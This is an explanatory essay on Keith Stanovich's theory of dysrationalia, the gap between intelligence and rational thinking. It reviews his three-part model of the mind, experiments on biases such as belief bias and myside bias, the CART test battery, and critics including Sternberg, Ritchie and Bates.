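# Stanovich's dysrationalia and the separation of intelligence from rationality

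## What dysrationalia means and the theory behind it

Dysrationalia is the failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, coined the word in 1993 on the model of "dyslexia" and developed the idea into a full theory in his book *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009). The term is used in educational and cognitive psychology and is not a medical diagnosis. By "intelligence" Stanovich means only what IQ tests and similar tests measure. He accepts that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, the pattern from which psychologists infer a common factor called general intelligence, or g. But he argues that people who score high on such tests can still often judge badly. How often is an empirical question on which psychologists disagree. The question also interests people who debate artificial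 intelligence because of the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent, however intelligent, could in principle have almost any final goal.

### The 1993 paper

In the early 1990s, researchers commonly identified a learning disability by a gap between a child's IQ and a particular skill. A child had dyslexia if he read much worse than expected from his IQ. A child who read just as badly but also had a low IQ did not qualify. Stanovich (1993), in *Dysrationalia*, pointed out that the number of people with such a disability therefore depends on what the IQ test includes. If test-makers added a good deal of reading to the test, poor readers would get lower IQ scores, the gap between their IQ and their reading would narrow, and some would no longer count as dyslexic even though they read no better. Conversely, IQ tests cover a small part of what might count as cognition,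 so any skill they leave out can show a gap, and each gap could be used to define a new disability.

Stanovich chose the skill of rational thinking. He defended the new category, which he called a "demonstration proof", but he also wanted it to make his colleagues think harder about the role of IQ in their definitions. He described people with dysrationalia as having difficulty forming beliefs, judging whether their beliefs are consistent, or working out which actions will achieve their goals. Kenneth Kavale, a special education researcher, objected that this sounded more like a thinking disorder than a learning disability, since it does not directly affect schoolwork. His complaint about the label is fair, but the later theory does not depend on the label.

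One of the paper's examples was William Crookes, the chemist who discovered thallium and whom spiritualist mediums repeatedly fooled. Another was a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society that admits people solely on a high IQ score. It found that 44% believed in astrology, 51% in biorhythms (fixed cycles that supposedly start at birth and govern a person's good and bad days) and 56% in extraterrestrial visitors. These figures show that a high IQ and a poorly supported belief sometimes go together, but without a comparison group they can't show whether IQ makes a difference. For astrology, it apparently does. Edwards, March and colleagues (2025) studied 8,553 Americans in *Intelligence and Individual Differences in Astrological Belief*, and PsyPost reported the result under the headline *Study finds intelligence and education predict disbelief in astrology*.

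### Two kinds of rationality, and Sternberg's objection

Whether the Mensa members were irrational depends on what the word means, and Stanovich uses it in two senses. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define instrumental rationality as taking the appropriate action given one's goals and beliefs, and epistemic rationality as holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. A saver who gives a small immediate reward too much weight relative to his later well-being is instrumentally irrational. Someone who is far surer of his answers than his record warrants is epistemically irrational. Neither definition includes a judgment of the goals themselves. In an email interview with Orbiter, *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, Stanovich said that even a perfectly rational world would contain conflicts of value, because more than one set of high-level values is compatible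 with rationality.

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist best known for his own broad theory of intelligence, criticized the Mensa example in 1993. He wrote that nobody had conclusively proved any of these beliefs false, so holding them was not evidence of dysrationalia. A year later he added that Stanovich risked calling people dysrational merely because he did not share their beliefs, and that others could misuse the label in the same way. Stanovich replied that his target was how people arrive at a belief, that is, how they weigh the arguments and evidence for and against it. He added that people can also misuse the concept of intelligence, which Sternberg had not abandoned.

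Stanovich has the stronger argument on the main point. Epistemic rationality requires a belief to fit the evidence, and a belief can fail to do so even if no one has disproved it. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) are less careful in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, where they write that epistemically rational beliefs must be true. By that standard, a false belief would be irrational even if someone reached it by reasoning well from misleading evidence. But Stanovich's reply also weakens his own example. The percentages show what the Mensa members believed but not how they came to believe it, so by his own standard they are indirect evidence at best.

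Sternberg also complained that the concept came with no theory of why people become dysrational and no way to measure it. Stanovich spent the next two decades answering this complaint.

### The three-part model

Stanovich's theory grew out of dual-process accounts of thinking, which separate intuition (Type 1 processing) from reflection (Type 2). In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) define Type 1 processing as running automatically once triggered and making little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processing needs working memory and lets people reason about situations they know to be imaginary. The two types often differ in speed and conscious effort, but those differences do not define them. Stanovich then divided Type 2 processing in two, giving three "minds" in all. He uses the word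 to mean levels of control and does not claim that the brain contains three separate systems.

Thinking starts in the autonomous mind. A face, a phrase or a familiar-looking problem triggers processes that evolved or became automatic through practice, and these produce a default response. The default is very often right. It is most likely to be wrong in what Evans and Stanovich call a hostile environment, where familiar cues don't help or where someone else, such as an advertiser, has arranged the cues for their own benefit.

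Whether a person sees a reason to interrupt the default response depends on the reflective mind, which consists of the person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions. Thinking dispositions are habits such as collecting information before making up one's mind, or matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. People who feel sure of their first answer spend less time rethinking it, and Evans and Stanovich note that this happens even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

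When the reflective mind starts an override, the algorithmic mind has to carry it out by holding back the default response. The person also needs a better response, and usually finds one by simulation, working out what would follow from different suppositions. Simulation requires what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs about the real world. To plan for a fire, for example, one has to imagine the house burning without believing that it is. Holding several suppositions in mind at once is hard, and people differ in how long and how well they can do it. According to the theory, tests of fluid intelligence (reasoning with unfamiliar material) measure this ability. In *Rationality and the reflective mind*, Stanovich therefore proposes that the reflective mind detects the need for a simulation and begins it, while the algorithmic mind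 sustains it.

Rationality is therefore a property of the whole person. In Evans and Stanovich's example, a person's face-recognition system can be efficient or inefficient, but not rational or irrational. The theory also makes intelligence one ingredient of rationality, so more intelligent people should do better whenever a problem calls for a long or difficult override, provided that they start one. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019), a handbook chapter on the model, attributes the imperfect correlation between intelligence and rationality to their different places in the model.

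### Capacity and the tendency to use it

An IQ test measures how well the algorithmic mind works once something prompts it, and the test itself provides the prompt. The examiner tells people to do their best, and each item has a clear question and a definite answer. Stanovich and Toplak add that IQ items offer no tempting wrong answer and that their instructions try to remove any doubt about how to read the problem. Outside the testing room, nobody gives such instructions. A person who can define "control group" when asked may still not think of one when he hears that most patients got better on a new drug. Stanovich (2008) also argues, in *Individual Differences in Reasoning and the Algorithmic/Intentional Level Distinction in Cognitive Science*, that intelligence tests capture differences at the algorithmic level and largely miss those at the "intentional" level, an older name for the reflective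 level.

Experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, illustrate the distinction. In three experiments from 1983, 71% of participants accepted this argument as valid: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. Only 10% accepted an argument of exactly the same form that ended in "some millionaires are not rich people". A later experiment, which Evans and Stanovich describe, compared people of different ability under different instructions. The abler participants could suppress their belief bias but did so only when the experimenters specifically told them to reason logically.

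A more charitable reading is that someone who has not been told to set aside what he knows about cigarettes may think he is being asked whether the conclusion is true, which is a sensible question. Critics often see this freedom of interpretation as a flaw in such tasks. Stanovich and Toplak see it as the tasks' merit, because how a person reads a problem without prompting is part of what they want to measure. Their reply is more convincing when the alternative reading leads to a plain mistake than when it gives a good answer to a different question, so a puzzle with only one defensible answer makes a better case.

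### Three sources of error

Stanovich's favourite puzzle of this kind comes from the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are yes, no and "cannot be determined".

In his 2009 Scientific American article *Rational and Irrational Thought*, Stanovich reports that more than 80% of people choose "cannot be determined", but the right answer is yes. We aren't told whether Anne is married, but the answer is the same either way. If she is married, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

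Two short suppositions are all the solution takes, which is well within most people's powers. Most people do in fact solve such problems when they know that they must go through the possibilities, for instance because "cannot be determined" is not on the list. Removing that option is a hint, of course, but the hint contains no logic. It only tells the solver that there is something to work out, and in the terms of the model it does the job that the reflective mind failed to do. Stanovich reports that people with high IQs are only slightly more likely than others to go through the possibilities unprompted. (The result sits oddly with his own definition of dysrationalia as an "inability" to think rationally. What most people lack here is the inclination.)

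He calls this source of error miserly thinking, because people are cognitive misers who by default use whatever mental process takes the least effort. The other two sources concern what people know. David Perkins, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, coined the word "mindware" for the rules, facts and strategies that a person can retrieve from memory when thinking, and a person may lack the mindware that a problem requires. Scientific American illustrates such a gap with a medical test. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is he to have the disease? The most common answer is 95%. Yet among 1,000 people there will be one true case and about 50 false positives (5% of the other 999), so the probability is 1 in 51, or roughly 2%. Someone who has never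 learned to take the rarity of a disease into account can distrust his first answer, think hard and still get it wrong. Schooling supplies some of this knowledge, but clever people can finish school without being taught to reason about probability.

Contaminated mindware is learned. Stanovich and Toplak define it as incorrect knowledge that leads to worse actions, and they include superstitions and conspiracy theories. Astrology is a standard example, since people have to learn the system before it can mislead them. This gives Stanovich a better explanation of the Mensa members than he had in 1993. Intelligence doesn't protect people from a bad idea if they never examine it, and IQ tests don't require them to examine it.

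### Whether rationality belongs inside intelligence

Eight years before Stanovich's paper, Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had drawn the boundary differently by treating rational thinking as part of intelligence. Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, restates the argument from his 1985 book *Rationality and Intelligence*. He wanted a definition of intelligence that was not simply "whatever the test measures", so he defined it as a set of general traits that help people achieve their rational goals, whatever those goals are. A trait is general if it is not tied to one kind of task or subject. Baron saw no reason to include capacities such as mental speed but exclude dispositions such as perseverance and open-mindedness. On his definition, a brilliant man who never questions his first impressions is less intelligent than his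 IQ suggests, and dysrationalia is not a separate condition.

Stanovich has responded to such broad definitions in general terms, without singling out Baron. He told Orbiter that theorists often include good judgement in their definitions of intelligence, but the tests psychologists actually use do not assess it. He and West argued that science advances by distinguishing concepts and that merging intelligence and rationality would serve no purpose. In Scientific American, writing about Sternberg and about Howard Gardner, who proposed several distinct intelligences, he also warned that broadening the term would backfire. After a century of testing, people hear "intelligence" and think of IQ, so any prestige the broader concept gains will go to the narrow test.

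Much of this dispute is about words. Both men distinguish capacities from dispositions, and both think dispositions matter greatly for good thinking. But one of Baron's points is not about vocabulary. He argues that perseverance and similar traits affect practically every display of intelligence, and that although test-makers could try to isolate pure capacities such as memory storage, they don't do so outside the laboratory. If he is right, an IQ score already includes some of what Stanovich assigns to the reflective mind, and the data do not separate the reflective and algorithmic minds as cleanly as the model does. Stanovich's own 1993 argument also applies to dysrationalia. If the standard IQ test included enough problems like Levesque's, fewer people would have dysrationalia, even though nobody would have become more rational. The separation he describes is between rationality and what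 IQ tests now measure, and its size depends on how often people who do well on those tests do badly on tests of rational thinking.

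## Experiments on single biases and beliefs

Stanovich began to measure this in the 1990s with Richard West, a psychologist at James Madison University. They gave university students problems from the research on biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had started in the 1970s, and compared the results with the students' SAT scores. The SAT is an American university entrance exam whose scores track general intelligence closely enough to stand in for an IQ test. The usual measure of such a link is the correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely two scores move together. Its square is the share of variance the scores have in common, so a correlation of .30 means they share 9%.

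### SAT scores and reasoning tasks

In 1998 Stanovich and West reported two experiments, one with about 180 students and one with about 530. In one task, students saw four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on the back. The answer is the A and the 7, because a 7 with an A on its back would break the rule, but few people choose that pair. Another task asked students to weigh a large survey of car owners against the heartfelt advice of a single friend.

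SAT scores correlated .39 with success on the card task, .35 to .38 with statistical problems like the one about cars, and .41 to .47 with avoiding belief bias. On four other tasks the correlations were only .17 to .24. One of these tasks measured outcome bias, in which people think better of a decision because it happened to turn out well. SAT scores had almost no link with overconfidence in one's general knowledge or with the tendency to project one's opinions onto other people.

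Performance on different tasks also correlated, at .25 to .40. Momentary slips would occur at random, so the errors were probably not all slips. On every task, some students with SAT scores below the group's average found the right answer, so a lack of computing power can't have been the only obstacle.

Stanovich and West later put the typical correlation between intelligence and performance on a probabilistic or scientific reasoning task at about .20 to .35. Even a correlation of .35 means the two share only 12% of their variance. The correlation was higher when tasks were combined. In the larger 1998 experiment, the total score on all seven tasks correlated .55 with the SAT, which is 30% of the variance.

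### One version or two

The strongest claims of independence came ten years later. Stanovich and West (2008) reported seven studies in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* and found no correlation between ability and many well-known biases. These included base-rate neglect (the error in the medical-test problem); anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it; the conjunction effect, in which people rate "a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "a bank teller"; and framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes what people choose. In their 2014 article, they stated the important condition that many of these results hold when each participant sees only one version of the problem.

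In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing problem, an outbreak will kill 600 people unless officials act. Under one programme, 200 people will be saved for certain. Under the other, there is a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain option. A second version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people will die under the first, and most people then prefer the gamble. Someone who sees only the first version has no particular reason to restate it in terms of deaths, however clever he is. Seeing both versions prompts him to compare them, though he still needs some ability to do the subtraction, notice that the choices are identical and make his answers match.

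A 2003 experiment on framing found this pattern, although it measured how much people enjoy thinking hard rather than how able they are. Enjoyment of thinking made no difference to how people responded to the first version of a problem, but those who enjoyed it more were more consistent once they had seen both versions. Kahneman was surely right that much of life is like seeing only one version. A shopper who reads "90% fat-free", for example, does not usually see "10% fat" beside it.

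However, this design can't show which individuals are biased. Choosing the certain option in the first version is defensible, and the bias appears only as a difference between two groups. Researchers can only test whether that difference shrinks as ability rises, and detecting this takes many participants. A finding of "no correlation" is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be on a test that gives each person a score.

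The results also depend on who takes part. In an experiment with 404 American and Canadian adults, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, gave each person one version of each of six problems and a ten-item ability test. The conjunction effect was as large among abler participants as among the rest, as in 2008. But abler participants were less prone to outcome bias, belief bias and, contrary to the 2008 result, anchoring. Stanovich and West had never claimed that all biases were independent of ability. In another experiment in 2008, abler students did better on the four-card problem, showed less belief bias, and were less likely to prefer, for example, a draw with 9 winning tickets in 100 to one with 1 in 10. On all of these tasks, a person can find the error within a single problem.

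### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate evidence and arguments in a way that favours one's prior opinions. Stanovich and West describe it as virtually independent of intelligence among university students, and avoiding it is their best example of a rational-thinking skill that IQ tests miss.

In one experiment by Stanovich and West, participants read that a particular German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. When asked, 78% said the United States should ban it. A second group read that the Ford Explorer had this record and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51% were in favour. (The figure was in fact the Explorer's.) The gap was just as large among participants above the median in intelligence as among those below it. Some of the gap may not be bias, since some Americans may feel that it is not their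 place to tell Germany what to ban. But the same pattern appeared in research without this problem, in which Stanovich and West examined 15 issues on which people's beliefs suited their own situation. Smokers, for example, were less likely to acknowledge the harm of second-hand smoke. The bias was not smaller in the more intelligent half of the sample on any of the 15 issues.

Other experiments suggest that intelligence improves people's arguments more than it reduces their bias. When the psychologist Paul Klaczynski asked people to criticize flawed studies, those with better verbal ability gave better criticisms, whether or not they liked the conclusion. But they were still harsher on studies whose conclusions they disliked, by the same margin as everyone else. In the 1980s, David Perkins had found that more intelligent people thought of more arguments, but intelligence was much less related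 to how many they thought of against their own side.

Stanovich's explanation is that these tasks don't tell people to set their opinions aside, whereas the belief-bias experiments, in which ability helped, did. This fits the three-part model well, but it doesn't show that all myside bias is irrational, because a person with good grounds for an opinion has some reason to check evidence against it more closely.

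### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several biases to students and asked them to rate how prone they and others were to each. Students with higher SAT scores had slightly larger blind spots. Students with larger blind spots were generally no less biased when tested, so their ratings did not simply reflect real differences in bias.

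The New Yorker covered this paper under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A post on the forum LessWrong, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, pointed out that the paper does not show that clever people are more biased in general. West and his colleagues had written that most biases are less common among more able people, so the blind spot was an exception.

The exception is real but small. Mandel and colleagues found a correlation of .20 between ability and the blind spot in two samples of adults, the 404 already mentioned and another 653. That correlation accounts for 4% of the variance. Its meaning is less certain, because the two samples showed different patterns. In the larger sample, abler people rated themselves as less biased but rated others much as everyone did. In the smaller one, they rated others as more biased but did not rate themselves differently. The questionnaire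 may also produce some of the effect. Participants read that people in general show a bias and are then asked whether the average person shows it, so a high rating for others may only mean that participants believed what they had just read.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Shane Frederick published this problem in 2005 as one of the three items in his Cognitive Reflection Test, and he found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong. They could obviously do the arithmetic. The problem is hard because its tempting wrong answer invites miserly thinking.

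In 2011 Maggie Toplak, West and Stanovich gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 346 students, of whom 56% solved none of the three items and 7% solved all of them. The students also took vocabulary and pattern-reasoning tests from a standard IQ battery, 15 short bias problems and a set of syllogisms. Combined scores on the bias problems and syllogisms correlated .49 with the Cognitive Reflection Test and .41 with the IQ measure. After the researchers controlled for intelligence, attention, working memory and self-reported thinking habits, the Cognitive Reflection Test explained a further 11% of the variance in rational thinking. Intelligence explained a further 4% after they controlled for the other measures.

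This is good evidence that the two IQ subtests miss something relevant to rational thinking, but it is less clear whether they miss a disposition to reflect. All three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test are small mathematical problems, and the study had no separate test of mathematical problem-solving. The researchers also suggested that the Cognitive Reflection Test is itself partly a measure of rational thinking. If so, the result shows that performance on one set of problems with tempting wrong answers predicts performance on another, but it does not explain why people give those answers.

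### Unfounded beliefs

The experiments so far mostly concern reasoning on the spot, but Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2019), in *“Dysrationalia” Among University Students*, looked at settled beliefs. They asked 159 students in Zagreb and Split about luck, astrology, superstition and extrasensory perception. Intelligence had practically no correlation with these beliefs (-.04). Rational thinking, measured with the Cognitive Reflection Test, bias problems and syllogisms, had a correlation of -.18, so students who reasoned better believed slightly less. The strongest predictor was how far students said they trusted their intuition (.35).

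Erceg and colleagues took this as a sign that dysrationalia could be a real phenomenon, but the evidence is weak. A correlation of -.18 explains only 3% of the variance, and in a group of 159 the difference between -.18 and -.04 could be due to chance. In the same students, intelligence and rational thinking correlated .43. The researchers warned that nearly all the students were intelligent and few were superstitious, and such limited variation makes a correlation harder to detect. The much larger American survey on astrology, which was not confined to students, did find a link with intelligence.

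### Narrow samples and unreliable tasks

Most of this research has the same problem of narrow samples. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* noted that students in the studies behind the table came from the upper half of SAT takers, and predicted much higher correlations in the general population. Stanovich and West agree that narrow samples lower their correlations. But restricting the range usually weakens a correlation without removing it, so the zero correlations for myside bias remain surprising.

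Unreliable tasks also lower correlations. If a person's answer to a single problem depends partly on luck, no other measure can predict it well. Psychologists have a standard correction for this:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

In the 2011 study, the 15 bias problems together had a reliability of only .48 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the rational-thinking score as a whole was about as reliable, and the IQ measure had a reliability of .90, correcting for unreliability raises the observed correlation from .41 to about .62. That may be too high, because the reliability formula gives lower values for tests whose items measure different things. But any such correction raises the correlation, and better measurement has produced higher figures. In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich gave correlations of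 .45 to .55 for probabilistic and scientific reasoning on the CART, his later test battery. For framing and anchoring, where the 2008 studies had found nothing, he gave .25 to .35.

In *Overemphasized “g”* (2017), Lazar Stankov, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argues that research on rationality should meet the standards that apply to intelligence tests. He says measures of bias should be reliable, correlate with one another well enough to define a single trait, and correlate moderately with intelligence. He and two colleagues had tested seven biases. The measures were reliable, but their average correlation was .06 with one another and .17 with intelligence. He therefore doubts that there is a broad trait of rationality.

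His results support Stanovich only in part. The measures were reliable, so random error does not explain their weak correlation with intelligence, as Stanovich would expect. But that weak correlation is poor evidence for a separate trait called rationality if the biases correlate even more weakly with one another. In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich accepts that no such single trait exists. He compares rationality to life stress, which researchers measure by adding up events such as divorce, illness and the loss of a job, though nobody expects these to occur together. The reply is coherent, but if rationality is a collection of separate skills, a person can be dysrational about sunk costs and sensible about probability, so calling him dysrational tells us little unless we say in what respect.

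Stanovich and West had already answered the statistical complaints in 2014, writing that correlations of this size allow large discrepancies even after correction for reliability and range. A calculation supports this. If both scores follow a bell curve and correlate at .35, about 39% of people with above-average intelligence will be below average in rational thinking. At .62, the corrected figure above, the share is still about 29%. But many of those people will be only slightly below average, and large gaps between the two scores become much rarer as the correlation rises.

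## Test batteries, factor analysis and a twin study

Because answers to single problems are unreliable, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak combined many kinds of problem into one test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART). They published it in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. The results were awkward for Stanovich because the total score correlated more strongly with measured intelligence than his earlier tasks had.

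### The CART

The CART has 20 subtests and may take several hours, although there are two shorter versions. Some subtests require reasoning about probabilities or scientific evidence. Others include a tempting wrong answer to detect miserly thinking. Others test knowledge, such as of personal finance, or detect contaminated mindware. The CART also measures four thinking dispositions.

In *Book Review: The Rationality Quotient*, Makay (2019) called the CART an enormous accomplishment but, like its authors, considered it still a prototype. He noted that the questions on finance and risk depend on the country, and that the authors had not yet addressed coaching. He also noted that the battery omits myside bias, which is strange given how much Stanovich emphasizes it. Still, adding one more subtest to the 20 would probably not have changed the overall result much.

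Stanovich and his colleagues compared the total score with a short verbal measure of ability, made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. The correlation was .695, so the two measures shared 48% of their variance. A single reasoning task typically shares 4 to 12%.

Some of this increase is simple arithmetic. If someone adds up *k* tasks, giving each the same weight, the total correlates with IQ as follows:

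r of total with IQ = *k* × *a* ÷ √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1) × *b*)

Here *a* is the average correlation of a task with IQ, and *b* is the average correlation of the tasks with one another. Suppose each task correlates .30 with IQ and .20 with every other task. The total of five such tasks correlates .50 with IQ, and the total of 20 correlates .61. The correlation rises because what the tasks share, including intelligence, accumulates in the total, while what is peculiar to each task tends to cancel out. If the tasks shared nothing except intelligence, *b* would be only .09 and the total of 20 would correlate .81 with IQ. So a total of otherwise unrelated skills can correlate strongly with IQ even when IQ predicts each skill rather badly.

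### Ritchie's criticism

Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, thought the .695 correlation refuted the book's own argument. Stanovich had spent years describing rationality as something that IQ tests miss, yet three short verbal tests predicted CART scores well. Ritchie mistakenly wrote that the CART shared "over two thirds" of its variance with IQ-type tests, though he gave the correct figure of nearly 50% later in the same sentence. He expected a fuller IQ test to raise the figure, which is plausible because three verbal tests are a limited measure of intelligence.

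Ritchie also asked whether the CART predicts anything in people's lives that an IQ test does not. Stanovich, West and Toplak, who developed it, had written that this question did not concern them, which Ritchie found baffling. A test with a new name and new-looking questions can still measure an old trait, so its developers need to show that it adds something.

This is a serious gap in the case for the CART, but not in the case for rationality tests in general. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of decision-making competence that Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues published in 2007. Scores on it correlated .61 with Raven's Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. Yet people who scored poorly reported more bad outcomes in their lives, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.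 A rationality test can therefore be worth giving even if it overlaps heavily with an intelligence test.

Ritchie's conclusion was milder than his metaphor suggested. He accepted that the link between intelligence and rationality was imperfect, that smart people could still do stupid things, and that poor rationality might explain some of those mistakes. But he rejected the claim that intelligence testing has a major gap.

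### Looking for a rationality factor

A total score reflects measurement error as well as whatever the test is meant to measure. To separate the two, psychologists estimate a latent factor, an unobserved trait that they infer from what several tests share. Random error in one test is unrelated to error in another, so in theory the factor excludes it. The correlation between a test and the factor is called the test's loading.

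Burgoyne and colleagues used this method with 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the surrounding city of Atlanta. About half had no college education, so the sample was much broader than the usual group of students. Everyone took ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and attention control, as well as four rationality tasks: the four-card problem, conjunction problems like the one about the bank teller, and two kinds of base-rate problem. In one kind, participants might learn that a group contained 996 women and 4 men, read about a randomly chosen member who sounded like a stereotypical man, and then have to say which sex that person was more likely to be. In the other kind, they estimated a probability from figures like those in the medical-test problem.

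Oddly, people who did better on the other tests gave probability estimates that were further from the correct answer, as Stanovich and West had also found in 1998. Burgoyne and colleagues left the estimation task out of the factor because including it would have made the factor hard to interpret. The omission is understandable, but it also makes rationality look more coherent than it is.

Even the other three tasks did not contribute equally. The conjunction problems had a loading of .86, the stereotype problems .57 and the four-card problems .33. On average, participants solved fewer than one of the ten card problems, so that task did little to distinguish between them. The factor therefore mostly reflects probabilistic reasoning.

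Rationality correlated .54 with a general intelligence factor, so the two shared 29% of their variance. If they were the same trait, the correlation would be 1, but a model that forced it to be 1 fitted the data much worse. Attention control had latent correlations of .85 with fluid intelligence and .79 with working memory, but only .49 with rationality. In this sample, the parts of intelligence correlated much more strongly with one another than with rationality.

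Attention control also helps to explain why intelligence and rationality overlap. One test of attention control requires people to look away from a flashing asterisk, although the natural response is to look at it. When the researchers took attention control into account, the correlation between fluid intelligence and rationality fell from .56 to .32. This fits Stanovich's model, in which the algorithmic mind has to hold back the default response.

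The rationality tasks still shared some variance after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. This might reflect a disposition to think things over, but the study did not measure dispositions, and it could equally reflect knowledge of probability or skill at questions in a similar format. Burgoyne and colleagues mention earlier work in which a measure of thinking dispositions explained a further 3% of the variance in rational thinking after accounting for SAT scores, a small contribution for the reflective mind, at least as questionnaires measure it.

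Erceg, Galić and Bubić, the Croatian researchers who had studied superstition among students, also looked for a common factor in well-known bias tasks. Their paper *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* reports two studies in which a single factor described the results best but explained only a modest part of the variance. They concluded that the tasks had "very little in common". The tasks' shared variance was related mostly to numeracy, which is skill with numbers and probabilities, and to actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view. In Stanovich's terms, numeracy is largely mindware and open-minded thinking is a disposition of the reflective mind. This is roughly what he would expect to find behind performance on the tasks, but the two do not form a strong general trait.

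### The twin study

Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*. Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* that Bates analysed data on 1,570 people from a long-running study of twins in Brisbane. They had taken tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern-finding, along with the Cognitive Reflection Test, the short set of problems that includes the bat and ball.

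Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes probably affect it. Researchers can also compare one trait in one twin with a different trait in the other. If a person's vocabulary predicts their twin's score on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and predicts it better in identical pairs, some of the same genes probably affect both.

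According to *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a summary by RiotIQ, which sells IQ tests, Bates compared three models. In the first, rationality was completely separate from intelligence. In the second, the two overlapped but rationality was partly distinct. The third model, in which rationality was part of general intelligence, fitted best. Bates told Dolan that irrationality was "one of the best IQ tests available" rather than something IQ tests miss.

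That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. His only measure of rationality was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose few items are all mathematical, and one of his ability tests was also numerical. The study didn't test whether intelligent people resist framing effects, know the limits of their knowledge or judge evidence fairly when they dislike it. Using only one test of rationality also makes it hard to identify a general trait, because whatever sets that test apart from IQ tests could be either rationality or a quirk of the questions.

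The size of the overlap may not be unusual. In an online discussion, *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, readers of the paper put the test's loading on general intelligence at .70. If they are right, general intelligence explains 49% of the variance in scores, almost the same as for the CART. Bates and Stanovich may then disagree more about what the remaining variance is than about the size of the overlap. Because the test is so short, much of that remaining variance must be noise.

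*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, by Meyer, Attali and colleagues, reports an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers who disagree design together. Kahneman took part, as did Frederick, who wrote the Cognitive Reflection Test. The researchers compared an eight-item version of the test with eight mathematical problems that were about as difficult but had no tempting wrong answer. The test items predicted the study's other outcomes better, and the researchers concluded that reflection is a trait in its own right. This answers the objection that the test measures only mathematics, but it doesn't directly contradict Bates, because the comparison was with mathematical aptitude and not with a full measure of general intelligence.

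Bates also argued that irrationality is not a matter of mindset because it is among the most heritable psychological traits, but a mindset can be heritable too. An earlier twin study, *Heritability of preferred thinking styles and a genetic link to working memory*, attributed 34% of the variation in people's preference for rational thinking to genes and the other 66% to the twins' separate experiences. Some of the genetic influence was shared with working memory. Bates did not measure this kind of preference, which in Stanovich's theory separates the reflective mind from the algorithmic one.

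### Stanovich's reply

Stanovich responded to evidence of this kind in the Beautiful Minds interview, which dates from 2024 or later. The interviewer, psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, said that in his own analyses a general factor of rationality correlated very strongly with general intelligence, and asked whether Stanovich had ever run a large analysis of that sort. Stanovich said he had not, because he does not expect such a factor.

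His reason is a distinction between reflective and formative measures. (This use of "reflective" is unrelated to the reflective mind.) A reflective measure picks up the effects of a single underlying trait. On the usual view of IQ tests, general intelligence raises a person's scores on vocabulary, number series and pattern puzzles, so a tester can swap one subtest for another and still measure much the same thing. In a formative measure, separate components together make up the concept, as in Stanovich's comparison with life stress. Divorce and bereavement both add to a person's stress, but stress is not their common cause. If researchers left bereavement out, they would be measuring something different.

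Stanovich argues that the components of rationality require different knowledge and involve different kinds of miserly thinking, so a factor analysis that assumes a single underlying trait will give misleading results. He now calls the CART's composite score one of his greatest regrets, because it suggested a trait analogous to g. He admits that his warning came late and that some of his earlier work may have misled people. The title of the CART book, *The Rationality Quotient*, probably added to the confusion, and Stanovich and West had already argued in 2014 for "rationality quotient (RQ) tests as well as IQ tests".

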